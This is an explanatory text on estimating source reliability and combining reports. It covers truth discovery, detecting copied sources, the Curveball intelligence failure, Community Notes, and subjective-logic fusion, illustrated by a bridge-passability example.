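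Even when nobody knows a source, the party relying on it may know something about similar sources. In describing TAF, the framework for streams of reports, Etuk and colleagues give the example of an analyst who has learned that sensors with low batteries tend to report badly. A source's owner, location and expertise may also help predict how it will report.

*Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013) describes programs that learn stereotypes from the features and behaviour of past partners. The programs apply these stereotypes to newcomers and can share them with others. Stereotypes can also help reveal bias in what others say about a source.

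This information fits naturally into the Beta estimate as the base rate. Suppose that sensors with low batteries have been right 40 per cent of the time and those with full batteries 90 per cent. A new sensor would then start at 0.40 or 0.90, depending on its battery, instead of 0.50. After eight right reports and no wrong ones, the figures would be 0.88 and 0.98. The features have a large effect on the estimate at first, but the effect shrinks as the sensor builds up a record.

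A newcomer can build a record only if someone considers its reports. TAF filters out reports from highly untrusted sources before processing the rest. If a system gave newcomers with certain features a low base rate and applied a similar filter, an honest source with those features might never get to prove itself, and the relying party would never discover that the stereotype was wrong. The system could avoid this by considering reports from some low-rated newcomers on questions that are easy to check.

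Etuk, Norman and Şensoy, in *Reputation-based Trust Evaluations through Diversity*, reject using stereotypes to judge new sources. Their method groups known sources that have similar features and make similar reports, but puts each newcomer in a group of its own, usually with a trust value of 0.5. They argue that an honest newcomer should not be distrusted because it resembles a group of liars, and that a liar should not gain trust by copying the features of an honest group.

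Jøsang and Ismail note that a participant with a bad reputation can start again under a new name. If the system ignores sources' features and starts every newcomer at 0.5, a source whose record puts it at 0.2 gains a lot by doing this. A base rate that reflects features would reduce the gain, provided that the source cannot change those features as easily as its name.

Using a feature is therefore best justified when it helps cause the errors and is hard to fake. Battery level meets the first condition, and also the second if the network measures it directly. A social-media profile that claims to belong to a local resident meets neither very well. Nationality or occupation may correlate with past errors without causing them, and misjudging a person does harm that misjudging a sensor does not.

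### Estimating reliability without checked answers

Records, referrals and features all depend on someone having found out which earlier reports were right. *Truth discovery* works without this ground truth. It estimates the answers and the reliability of the sources together, assuming that reliable sources give right answers more often. The program starts with a guess at either the answers or the sources' reliability, then alternates between two steps until the results stop changing. One step counts each source's errors against the current answers, and the other updates the answers by weighting each report by its source's estimated reliability.

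Dawid and Skene published an early version in 1979, for cases in which several doctors assess the same patients and nobody knows the patients' true condition. They used a procedure called *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current error rates of the sources, calculate the probability of each possible answer to each question.
2. Using those probabilities, calculate the error rates again.

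If "yes" has a probability of 0.8, a source's "yes" can count as 0.8 of a right answer and 0.2 of a wrong one. Dawid and Skene also estimated separate error rates for each possible true answer. For a yes-or-no question, one rate is how often a source says "yes" when the answer is yes, and the other is how often it says "yes" when the answer is no. If the two rates are equal, the source's "yes" gives no evidence about the answer, even if it is often right.

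TruthFinder (Yin, Han and Yu, 2007) applies the idea to websites that disagree about facts. A site's trustworthiness is the average confidence in the facts it states, and the confidence in a fact depends on the trustworthiness of the sites that state it. In the basic version, a fact stated by two sites with trustworthiness 0.9 and 0.6 has a confidence of 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. TruthFinder also lets similar statements support each other, so a slightly different version of an author's name does not count as a complete contradiction.

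A simplified loop is small enough to work by hand. Three sources answer five yes-or-no questions, where 1 means yes:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program starts with the majority answers. Measured against these, A is right four times out of five, and B and C three times each. Adding the two imaginary reports gives accuracies of 5/7, 4/7 and 4/7. The program then turns each accuracy p into a weight:

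weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A source's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the source is right. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero. If the sources' errors are independent, adding their weights is the correct way to combine them. A gets 0.92, and B and C get 0.29 each.

On the first four questions A has the support of one other source, so those answers stay the same. On the fifth, A's "yes" has a weight of 0.92 against 0.58 for the other two together. The answer changes to yes, and the program scores the sources again:

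| | Right in round 1 | Weight | Right in round 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.92 | 5 | 1.79 |
| B | 3 | 0.29 | 2 | −0.29 |
| C | 3 | 0.29 | 2 | −0.29 |

B and C now appear to be wrong more often than right, so their weights are negative and their answers count as evidence for the opposite. On the first four questions they disagree with each other and cancel out, which leaves A's 1.79 and a probability of 0.86 for yes. On the fifth they both say no, which adds 0.58 to the total for yes and raises its probability to 0.91. The program is therefore most confident about the one question on which it disagrees with the majority. No answer changes, so the loop stops at 11111.

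That may be correct. A agreed with one of the other sources on each of four questions, while B and C agreed with each other on only one. But A would have given the same answers by saying yes to every question without looking.

The result also depends on where the loop starts. If the program starts by treating B as always right, A scores two out of five and C scores one. B's weight is then large enough to keep all of B's answers in place, and the loop settles at 11000. If the program starts by treating C as always right, the loop settles at 00110. At least two of these three results must be wrong, but the loop does not flag the errors because each result is consistent with its own estimates of reliability.

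Checking a single answer can change the results for other questions. Suppose the analyst learns that the answer to question 3 is no. The program fixes that answer and takes the majority on the rest, which gives 11010. B now scores four, A three and C two, for weights of 0.92, 0.29 and −0.29. On question 4, the "yes" answers from A and C cancel out, so B's "no" decides the result. The answers become 11000, and further rounds do not change them. Checking question 3 has therefore also reversed the results for questions 4 and 5.

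Shared errors are the most serious danger. If most sources repeat the same false story, the loop lowers the ratings of the sources that contradict it, and their later reports carry less weight even on questions where the others have no information. More data will not correct this if the majority keeps making the same errors. The four social-media accounts in the bridge example could earn excellent ratings by reposting one another, so the program must check for copying before it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

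Even when sources' errors are independent, the program must assume that sources are generally right more often than wrong. If it reversed every answer and assumed that each source was wrong as often as it had seemed right, the reports would fit just as well. Choosing between the two versions requires outside knowledge, such as a few checked answers or a source with an established record.

Etuk and colleagues mention a system that applies maximum likelihood, the principle behind Dawid and Skene's method, to reports from the public. People tend to post about a flooded road but not about a dry one, so a lack of posts does not mean that a road is clear. A suitable model estimates how often each person reports something true and how often they report something false, without treating a missing report as a "no".

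Many people also post only once or twice about an event. Even if a person's only report were known to be right, the uncertainty about that person would still be two-thirds. With so little evidence about each person, the weights depend largely on the starting assumptions about members of the public.

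## Finding sources that are independent of one another

Reliability ratings describe sources one at a time. Anyone combining several reports also needs to know whether the sources are *independent*. Two sources are independent if, for any given true state of affairs, an error by one gives no information about whether the other is wrong. Two good thermometers on the same hill agree every day because both track the actual temperature. They are dependent only if something makes them wrong together, such as parts from the same faulty batch.

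*Double counting* means treating one observation as if it were several. In *circular reporting*, others repeat a report until it returns to the relying party looking like confirmation. Suppose a source is right three times in four on yes-or-no questions. If the relying party starts from even odds, one report from this source makes the odds 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If four websites repeat the report and a program treats all five reports as independent and equally reliable, it calculates odds of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1, a probability of 0.996, although the evidence still supports only 0.75.

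### Curveball

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence, in a joint National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons. They also stated that Iraq had mobile plants for making them. Investigators found no such plants after the invasion. The president set up the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its 2005 *Case Study* on Iraq traces the claim about mobile plants almost entirely to one informant, code-named Curveball. The National Security Archive (2007) names him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan and describes him as the main source on biological weapons for Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

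Germany's intelligence service controlled Curveball and passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The agency's branch for human sources did not try to check him, because it saw itself as a "conduit". It distributed almost 100 of his reports on mobile plants between January 2000 and September 2001. The CIA could not question him itself until March 2004.

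The assessments became more certain as Curveball's reports accumulated. In a December 2000 paper, analysts attributed the claim to a single source and wrote that the agencies could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001, analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three. In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies moved from judging that Iraq *could* have biological weapons to judging that it did. The WMD Commission found that they based this change largely on Curveball's reports.

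The estimate attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources, and analysts believed that they had a good deal of corroboration:

| What seemed to corroborate Curveball | What it amounted to |
|---|---|
| A second asylum seeker | One report, in June 2001, which he contradicted in October 2003 |
| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | One report, from a man whom the Pentagon's own agency had labelled a fabricator in May 2002 |
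| A fourth source | One report, from a source who also proved problematic |
| Technical detail, and a design that US contractors found would work | Evidence that such a plant was possible |
| Intelligence confirming buildings that he described | Evidence that he knew the places |
| Iraqi military papers on "mobile fermentation" | Evidence that Iraqis had discussed the idea |

The agency issued a warning about the exile group's source but did not withdraw his report, so analysts could still use it. To avoid doing so, they had to remember the warning and recognise the report as his. They began using it again in July 2002, two months after the warning.

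Endorsements from other countries added to the impression of agreement. At a meeting in 2001, all the intelligence services present judged Curveball's core reporting reliable. But at least one foreign service that backed him was also receiving his reports, so its endorsement was another opinion on the same testimony and added no new observation of Iraq.

Independent sources corroborated only the surroundings of his story, such as the location of buildings. A CIA officer argued in December 2002 that these details showed he had been to a site but not that he knew of any weapons work there. The best independent evidence was against his central claim. Images of one site showed a wall across the path that he said the trailers used. Two foreign services had noticed the wall in 2001. Analysts set the images aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them.

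After the invasion, his former supervisors said that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed its secret programme began. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. When the CIA finally questioned him, he could not explain the six-foot wall. The agencies withdrew all his reports.

In one episode the corroboration was circular. In spring 2003 coalition forces found two trailers, and a CIA paper cited them as evidence of the programme that Curveball had described. His story had given analysts a reason to see the trailers as weapons plants, and when shown photographs of them, he picked out parts that he said resembled those in the plants he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for producing hydrogen.

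The commission found no evidence that any organisation had directed Curveball, and its account does not show that the other three sources copied him. The main error was therefore counting reports instead of sources. The commission saw the same effect in the President's Daily Brief, where a "daily drumbeat" of items on one topic could look like confirmation even if they all came from one person. A senior CIA officer who had heard that Curveball might be a fabricator thought it "no big deal" at first, because he assumed other sources supported the claim. The agencies had no electronic means of tracing a finished paper back to its sources.

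### Grouping sources that report alike

Curveball's reports came under one code name, so a list of reports by source would have exposed the problem. Dependence is harder to spot among sources with different names. In their 2012 *diversity model*, Etuk and colleagues group sources that have similar features and make similar reports, then question one source from each group. They wanted to save time and bandwidth in networks where every query uses resources. *TIDY* (2013) develops the approach, adds avoiding double counting as a reason for it, and describes the difficulty as telling fact from rumour.

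The model first measures how far apart two sources are in their observable features, such as organisation, profession or location:

feature distance = √(w₁ × (difference in feature 1)² + w₂ × (difference in feature 2)² + …)

Each weight w lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how important the feature is. In Etuk and colleagues' example, customers rate a delivery company, and location may matter more than age or profession because customers in remote areas may get worse service. Suppose location has a weight of 1, age a weight of 0.1, and both features run from 0 to 1. Two customers in the same village whose ages differ by 0.6 are then 0.19 apart, while two of the same age at opposite ends of the location scale are 1 apart.

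The model then compares what the sources have reported in answer to the same queries:

report distance = √(sum of the squared differences between their reports) / number of reports

Etuk and colleagues illustrate this with three sources that each gave four ratings:

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Source 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Source 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

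Sources 1 and 3 differ only at time 3, by one point, so their distance is √1 / 4 = 0.25. Sources 1 and 2 differ by 3, 4, 4 and 3 points. The squares of these differences add up to 50, so the distance is √50 / 4 = 1.77. Sources 2 and 3 are 1.64 apart. Sources 1 and 3 are therefore candidates for the same group, if their features are also similar.

The formula divides by the number of reports after taking the square root, so two sources that always differ by two points are 1.0 apart after four reports but only 0.2 apart after 100. Etuk and colleagues compare all sources over the same period, which keeps any one comparison fair, but a cut-off that works for a short period would be too lenient for a long one. Dividing before taking the root would solve the problem.

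A group's similarity is one minus the average distance between its members, calculated once for features and once for reports. To form the groups, the program goes through these steps:

1. Put every source in a group of its own.
2. Find the two groups whose features are closest.
3. Merge them if the new group would pass two thresholds, one for similar features and one for similar reports.
4. Repeat until no further merger passes both.

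In their simulations, Etuk and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.8 for features and 0.9 for reports. If the ratings in the example run from 0 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, the report distance shrinks to 0.06 between sources 1 and 3 and to 0.44 between sources 1 and 2. The first pair then has a similarity of 0.94, which is above the report threshold, and the second has a similarity of 0.56, which is below it.

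A source must meet both thresholds to join a group, so one that shares the group's features but reports differently stays on its own. Being equally trustworthy is not enough for two sources to be merged. Two excellent organisations may both be right nine times in ten but make different mistakes, and a relying party would want to hear from both. A group may also consist entirely of liars, because the model groups sources by whether they report alike and assesses their truthfulness separately.

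The program then picks one source at random from each group and weights its report by the group's trust, which is the average of the expected reliabilities of its members:

combined report = sum of (report × group trust) / sum of group trust

A group of 40 sources therefore gets no more weight than an equally trusted group of one. This is right if the 40 repeat one another exactly. If they only tend to agree, each report contains some new information, and the program discards 39 of the reports. Etuk and colleagues also allow the program to choose sources in other ways. It might take more members from trusted groups for a risky decision, or question several groups of less knowledgeable sources if experts cost too much.

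Etuk and colleagues' framework for streams of reports, TAF, handles reports that arrive without anyone asking for them. The program sorts each batch of reports by group and fuses the opinions within each group. It discounts each group's opinion according to how far the group is trusted, then fuses the results across groups. The researchers chose this order so that unreliable sources would do less harm when they were in the majority.

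The order matters because discounting a group's combined opinion limits how certain that opinion can be. If the relying party's belief in a group's reliability is 0.6, the group's opinion keeps an uncertainty of at least 0.4 after discounting, however many members agree. If the program instead discounted each member first and then fused the results as independent, the uncertainty would shrink towards zero as more members agreed.

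### How few sources are enough

Etuk and colleagues tested the 2012 model on 100 simulated sources. The true value was zero, and a source acting alone reported it with a large random error. A source could instead conform to its neighbours in the network and report nearly the same value as they did. The researchers varied the share of sources that did this, which they call *group behaviour*, and later replaced some sources with liars who reported values close to 2.

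The number of sources that the program queried fell as group behaviour or lying increased:

| Share of sources that conform (first row) or lie (other rows) | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing group behaviour, no liars | 99 | 81 | 64 | 46 | 29 | 12 |
| Increasing lies, group behaviour at 20% | 81 | 68 | 52 | 35 | 19 | 4 |
| Increasing lies, group behaviour at 80% | 29 | 26 | 21 | 15 | 9 | 4 |

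When the sources did not behave as groups, the program queried 99 of the 100. Querying all of them was slightly more accurate, since independent errors tend to cancel out. As group behaviour increased, the average of all the sources moved towards the groups' views, while the diversity model made smaller errors with fewer queries.

The researchers also compared the diversity model with choosing the same number of sources at random, or choosing the most trusted ones. In the test without liars, choosing by trust did worst. No source was really better than another, so the trust ratings contained no useful pattern. When there were liars, choosing by trust did much better than random choice or querying every source, though not as well as the diversity model.

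The liars in this test were unusually easy to group because each reported almost the same false value every time, while honest sources varied widely. Liars who took turns or added random errors to their reports would look less alike. Etuk and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed consistent deception. They also assumed that the program already knew which features mattered, and they gave the sources only one kind of feature.

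A later version, DRIL, learns which features go with similar reports. In Etuk, Norman and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for Truth Discovery under Resource Constraints*, the program also learns how many sources to query from each group. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn a high reward. Here the reward combines accuracy and savings:

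reward = λ × (1 − relative error) + (1 − λ) × share of the query cost saved

With λ = 0.8, accuracy counts four times as much as savings. Suppose that every query costs the same, and that querying all 100 sources gives an error of 5 per cent while querying ten gives an error of 7 per cent. Querying all 100 saves nothing, so it scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Querying ten saves 90 per cent, so it scores 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.92.

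The researchers again simulated 100 sources, this time with three profiles. Sources with the same profile gave similar reports 80 per cent of the time. DRIL earned a higher reward than a system that queried every source and discounted the reports by trust. This was almost guaranteed, because a system that queries every source earns no reward for savings. More usefully, the two systems did not differ significantly in accuracy, even though DRIL queried far fewer sources. Both were more accurate than a third method, which chose its sample to minimise the variation in its estimate. Sources that repeat one another vary little, so low variation can indicate dependence as easily as accuracy.

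DRIL must eventually be given the true value, although this may happen after the decision. An analyst who never finds out whether the bridge was passable could not train it. In their journal paper, *How to trust a few among many*, Etuk, Norman and colleagues (2017) similarly found that their approach did significantly better than existing ones when the query budget was small and equally well when it was unlimited. The 2012 and 2015 tests used simulated sources that the researchers had grouped themselves, so they do not show how often real sources fall into groups that a program can find.

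### Detecting copying from shared mistakes

The diversity model treats any similarity in sources' reports as a reason to group them, so it may merge good sources that agree because they are right. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava avoid this by treating shared errors as stronger evidence of dependence than shared correct answers. There is usually one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources will often both be right but will seldom make the same mistake.

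Suppose that each source is wrong 20 per cent of the time and that every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. A copier takes 80 per cent of its answers from the other source and finds the rest itself. The probabilities for one question are:

| | If independent | If one copies the other | How many times likelier under copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.16 | 40 |
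| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

A program multiplies the figures in the last column for the questions that both sources answered. In the example about researchers' employers, the third and fourth sources share two right answers and three wrong ones. This pattern is about 94,000 times more likely if one copies the other than if they are independent. The first two sources share three right answers and differ on two, which is about 14 times more likely if they are independent.

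The third source is wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. With a better estimate of the error rate, 60 per cent, copying is still about 12,000 times more likely to produce the pattern for the third and fourth sources.

The pattern shows that two sources are dependent but not which one copied. To identify the likely copier, Dong and colleagues compare each source's accuracy on the shared answers with its accuracy on the answers the two do not share. A large difference in either direction makes a source more likely to be the copier.

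A program can identify shared mistakes only by estimating which answers are wrong, and copying distorts that estimate. Dong and colleagues repeatedly estimate the correct answers, the accuracy of the sources and the probability of copying. The program reduces the vote of any source that has probably copied another. Like other truth discovery methods, this one can settle on the wrong result if copied errors dominate from the start.

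Yes-or-no questions make copying harder to detect because there is only one way to be wrong. With the same error and copying rates, a shared mistake is only 4.2 times more likely if one source copies another, compared with 40 times in the table. A program therefore needs a longer record to identify copying. A better method would be to compare details, such as the same misspelt street name or wrong time.

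### Following the route of a report

If reports carry their *provenance*, a record of where they came from and what happened to them on the way, the relying party can look for common origins directly. Wang, Cho and colleagues, in *Trust and Independence Aware Decision Fusion in Distributed Networks*, apply this to networks in which sensors, vehicles and people pass reports along. Every participant that creates, forwards or changes a report adds an entry to its record. The program ignores those that only forwarded it and compares the rest:

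independence = (length of the longer list − participants on both lists) / length of the longer list

If a field office and a headquarters each edit both the patrol's report and the drone's before the analyst receives them, each report's list has three names, two of which are the same. The second report to arrive then has an independence of one-third. If the two offices had forwarded the reports unchanged, the lists would have no names in common and the independence would be 1.

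The program compares each new report with all the earlier ones and uses the lowest independence value. It multiplies the report's belief by trust and then by independence, and treats the remainder as ignorance. For example, a belief of 0.8 with a trust of 0.75 would become 0.6, and an independence of one-third would reduce that to 0.2. Trust in a report depends on which participants processed it, how complete it is and how recent it is.

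The measure always treats the first report to arrive as fully independent, even if a later one from the same origin is better. It also wrongly penalises separate observations that pass through the same honest office, but not false reports from two liars who agree on a story by telephone and send it by different routes. Participants may leave out parts of the record, although Wang and colleagues assume that they cannot falsify it.

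Wang and colleagues simulated 100 moving participants, including 5 to 25 attackers who all reported the same false answer. The ten participants nearest to each target observed it. Over 20 runs of 1,000 decisions each, the full system, which used both trust and independence, made more correct decisions than either a version that used only trust or one that used neither. Its advantage grew with the number of attackers.

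The systems differed more dangerously in their confidence. In the two simpler systems, confidence fell at first as attackers joined. It then rose again even as errors became more frequent, because the false reports had become the majority and agreed with one another. The full system did not show this reversal, even with 25 attackers.

Waiting for more reports helped only for a while. With ten observers per target, later reports mostly repeated earlier ones, so they barely increased the share of correct decisions. Confidence eventually fell as the older reports went out of date.

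### Community Notes

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, uses a related idea in Community Notes, a system that lets volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to the public only if people who usually disagree with one another agree that it is helpful. Twitter began testing the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch.

Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rating model. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The program tries to predict every rating with this formula:

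predicted rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

The program infers people's viewpoints from their ratings, placing people who tend to like the same notes near each other on a scale. If a note appeals to people at one end of the scale, their viewpoint can explain its good ratings. The note's helpfulness score reflects the approval that viewpoints do not explain, and in the basic model a note needs a score of about 0.40 to appear.

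The program chooses the numbers that predict the ratings best, but it also charges a penalty for large ones. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03), so the program prefers to explain praise by viewpoint whenever it can. To see the effect, leave out the general average and the raters' generosity, and place the two camps at +1 and −1:

| Who rates the note helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
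|---|---|---|
| Only people at +1 have rated it, and all approve | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Equal numbers at +1 and −1, and all approve | 0 | 0.87 |

If only one camp approves of a note, a thousand more approving ratings from that camp would not get it published. When both camps approve, no single viewpoint can explain why, so the model attributes their approval to the note itself. Agreement between people who usually disagree counts for more because their errors are less likely to have a common cause. Both camps can still make the same mistake, which the model cannot detect.

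The diversity model chooses one person from each group. Community Notes instead keeps all the ratings and gives less credit for agreement it could have predicted, which suits a public system where people choose what to rate.

Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that reposts fell by 46 per cent and likes by 44 per cent after a note was attached to a post. Over the post's whole life, reposts fell by only about 12 per cent, because much of the sharing happens before the note appears. These figures measure how people respond to notes, not whether the notes are true.

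Requiring agreement across viewpoints also keeps most notes from the public. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of submitted notes had never appeared. Some were poor, but an accurate note on a divisive subject can also fail if one camp rejects it or too few people rate it.

In July 2025, X began a pilot that let AI programs submit notes for people to rate. In February 2026, it started testing notes that an AI drafts at a contributor's request and other contributors can help improve. Faster drafting could reduce the delay, but notes still need agreement between raters. That agreement also matters more now, because drafts from similar language models may contain the same errors.

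### The bridge accounts

The four social-media accounts that call the bridge passable have each been right six times and wrong twice. Suppose the analyst finds that all four answered the same eight yes-or-no questions and got the same two wrong. With the error and copying rates used above, any two of the accounts are about 53 times more likely to have this record if one copies the other than if neither does. If the analyst had initially put the probability of copying at 0.1, it would now be about 0.85.

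The account holders may all watch the river from the same street and have misjudged it on the same two foggy mornings, without copying one another. They would still be dependent, because whatever misled one would have misled the others. The analyst can therefore group them without deciding whether they copied or shared a viewpoint.

The diversity model gives the same result. The four accounts have similar features because they are all local social-media accounts, and the distance between their past reports is zero, so they form one group with a trust of 0.70. The patrol and the drone have different features and observe the bridge in different ways, so each forms its own group, with a trust of 0.75 for the patrol and 0.90 for the drone.

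If "passable" counts as 1 and "not passable" as 0, treating all six sources as separate groups gives a weighted average of 2.80 / 4.45 = 0.63, which favours "passable". With three groups, the average is 0.70 / 2.35 = 0.30, which favours "not passable". Grouping also changes the unweighted count from four to two for "passable" to two to one against. The averages are not probabilities that the bridge is passable.

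## Combining the reports

An analyst who knows how far to trust each source, and which sources belong together, can discount their reports and then combine them. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, discounts and combines them in a single step.

### Discounting a report

In subjective logic, the trust in a source and the report from that source are both opinions. Jøsang and colleagues, in their paper on trust revision, multiply the belief and disbelief in a report by the projected probability of the trust opinion, P:

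new belief = P × reported belief
new disbelief = P × reported disbelief
new uncertainty = 1 − new belief − new disbelief

The report keeps its base rate. With complete trust the report stays as it was, and with complete distrust it becomes vacuous.

TAF, the framework by Etuk and colleagues, uses the stricter rule that Jøsang and Ismail apply to referees. This rule weights a report only by the belief in the trust opinion and ignores that opinion's base rate. Encyclopedia.pub's *Evidence-based Subjective Logic* describes a variant that applies the weight to the evidence behind the report.

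Jøsang and colleagues give an example in which the trust opinion is (0.20, 0.40, 0.40, 0.75), with a projected probability of 0.50, and the report is (0.45, 0.35, 0.20, 0.25). By the usual conversion, the report represents 4.5 observations for the statement and 3.5 against. The three rules give:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report as received | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
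| Scaled by projected trust (0.50) | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| Scaled by belief alone (0.20) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Evidence multiplied by projected trust | 0.375 | 0.292 | 0.333 | 0.458 |

As uncertainty grows, the projected probability moves towards the report's base rate of 0.25.

The choice between projected trust and belief alone matters most for strangers. The tourist who asks a stranger where the locals eat would accept his advice almost fully if she scaled it by projected trust, but would discard it if she scaled it by belief alone, because she has no evidence about him. Using belief alone is safer where an enemy can keep inventing new sources, but it also gives honest newcomers no influence.

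Weighting the evidence works badly when a source gives an opinion with no uncertainty, such as simply "passable". That opinion corresponds to unlimited evidence, which is still unlimited when halved. The rule suits sources that report how many observations they have made, provided they do not exaggerate.

Little evidence shows which rule is best. Jøsang and colleagues say that discounting models lack a benchmark because people pass on trust in idiosyncratic ways. In *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues took an empirical approach and proposed new operators based on a geometric reading of opinions. According to course slides from the University of Illinois, when reports passed along a chain, these operators estimated the true credibility of sources better than others did. Their fusion operator weights each opinion by the belief in its source plus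 half the uncertainty, which equals projected trust when the base rate is 0.5.

### Adding or averaging the evidence

The best way to fuse two opinions depends on whether they rest on separate evidence. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (Jøsang, 2007) describes two sensors that watch the same process. Observations made at different times are independent and should be added, while those made at the same time should be averaged.

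*Cumulative fusion* adds the evidence. For two opinions, not both free of uncertainty, the formulas are:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)
u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

*Averaging fusion* takes the mean of the evidence:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂)
u = 2u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

Disbelief follows the same formula as belief, with d in place of b. The formula multiplies each source's belief by the other's uncertainty, so the more certain source has more influence.

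Suppose two people each watch the ferry for eight days and see it sail on six of them. Each has the opinion (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), where the numbers are belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If they watched on different days, together they saw 12 sailings in 16 days, and cumulative fusion gives (0.67, 0.22, 0.11). If they watched on the same eight days, averaging fusion correctly leaves the opinion at (0.60, 0.20, 0.20).

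People who have the same evidence can still disagree about it. Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, imagines two people watching someone draw coloured balls from an urn. One of them is colour-blind and sometimes mistakes red for green. Their opinions may conflict, but they have seen the same draws, so averaging their opinions is appropriate. A jury is similar, since adding jurors does not add to the evidence the court has heard.

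Averaging also counts people who have no evidence. If one of the ferry watchers had seen nothing, the average would be three sailings and one cancellation, or (0.50, 0.17, 0.33). *Weighted fusion* weights each opinion by 1 − u before averaging the evidence, so a vacuous opinion has no effect. Jøsang recommends plain averaging for a survey in which a lack of opinion should lower confidence, and weighted fusion for a panel of doctors in which those without a view leave the decision to the others.

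van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, compare the methods on three opinions: (0.10, 0.30, 0.60), (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) and (0.70, 0.10, 0.20). All have a base rate of 0.5.

| Method | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 0.651 | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.721 |
| Averaging | 0.509 | 0.164 | 0.327 | 0.673 |
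| Weighted | 0.562 | 0.146 | 0.292 | 0.708 |

The probabilities differ by only 0.05, but averaging leaves more than twice as much uncertainty as cumulative fusion. An analyst who looked only at the probability could easily miss that the choice of method mattered.

### Solving the bridge example

The patrol and the drone report that the bridge is impassable, and the four social-media accounts report that it is passable. The expected reliabilities are 0.75 for the patrol, 0.90 for the drone and 0.70 for each account. Before the reports arrive, the analyst considers the two answers equally likely.

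Under Bayes' rule, a source that is right with probability p multiplies the odds of its answer by p / (1 − p). This assumes that the source is equally accurate whichever answer is true. The factor is 3 for the patrol, 9 for the drone and 2.33 for each account. If the accounts count separately, the odds that the bridge is passable are

2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 / (3 × 9) = 1.10

which is a probability of 52 per cent. If they count as one source, the odds are 2.33 / 27 = 0.086, or 8 per cent.

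For subjective logic, each report is a flat statement with no uncertainty. Discounting by projected trust gives the following opinions on "the bridge is passable":

| Source | Belief, disbelief, uncertainty | Equivalent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 6 against |
| Drone | 0, 0.90, 0.10 | 18 against |
| Each account | 0.70, 0, 0.30 | 4.67 for |

Cumulative fusion then adds the evidence. If the analyst treats the four accounts as separate sources, they provide 18.67 observations for "passable", and the patrol and the drone provide 24 against it. The fused opinion is (0.42, 0.54, 0.04), with a projected probability of 44 per cent. To count the accounts as one source, the analyst first averages their four identical opinions, which leaves the opinion unchanged. There are then 4.67 observations for "passable" and still 24 against it, so the fused opinion is (0.15, 0.78, 0.07),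 with a projected probability of 18 per cent.

Discounting by belief alone would give almost the same results, 44 and 20 per cent, because all six sources have records and the base rates contribute little to the trust in them. The results depend far more on whether the accounts are independent than on which discounting rule the analyst uses.

The analyst can allow for a shared origin without being certain of it. Suppose the four accounts are equally likely to be fully independent or to repeat a single report. If the bridge is impassable, the probability that all four are wrong is about 0.008 (0.3⁴) if they are independent, but 0.3 if they repeat one report. With both possibilities included, Bayes' rule gives a 10 per cent chance that the bridge is passable. Even if the analyst had put the chance of a shared origin at only one in ten, the result would be 22 per cent, much lower than the 52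 per cent for fully independent accounts.

### Why the two methods differ

Part of the difference arises because the two methods define "trust" differently. In Bayes' rule, 0.70 is the probability that an account's report is right, so one report of "passable", with no other evidence, makes "passable" 70 per cent probable. Discounting keeps 0.70 as belief and adds half of the remaining 0.30, according to the base rate, which gives 85 per cent. This in effect allows for the chance that an unreliable source may still be right by luck. Even if a source tossed a coin to choose its report, discounting by projected trust would give its "passable" a probability of 75 per cent.

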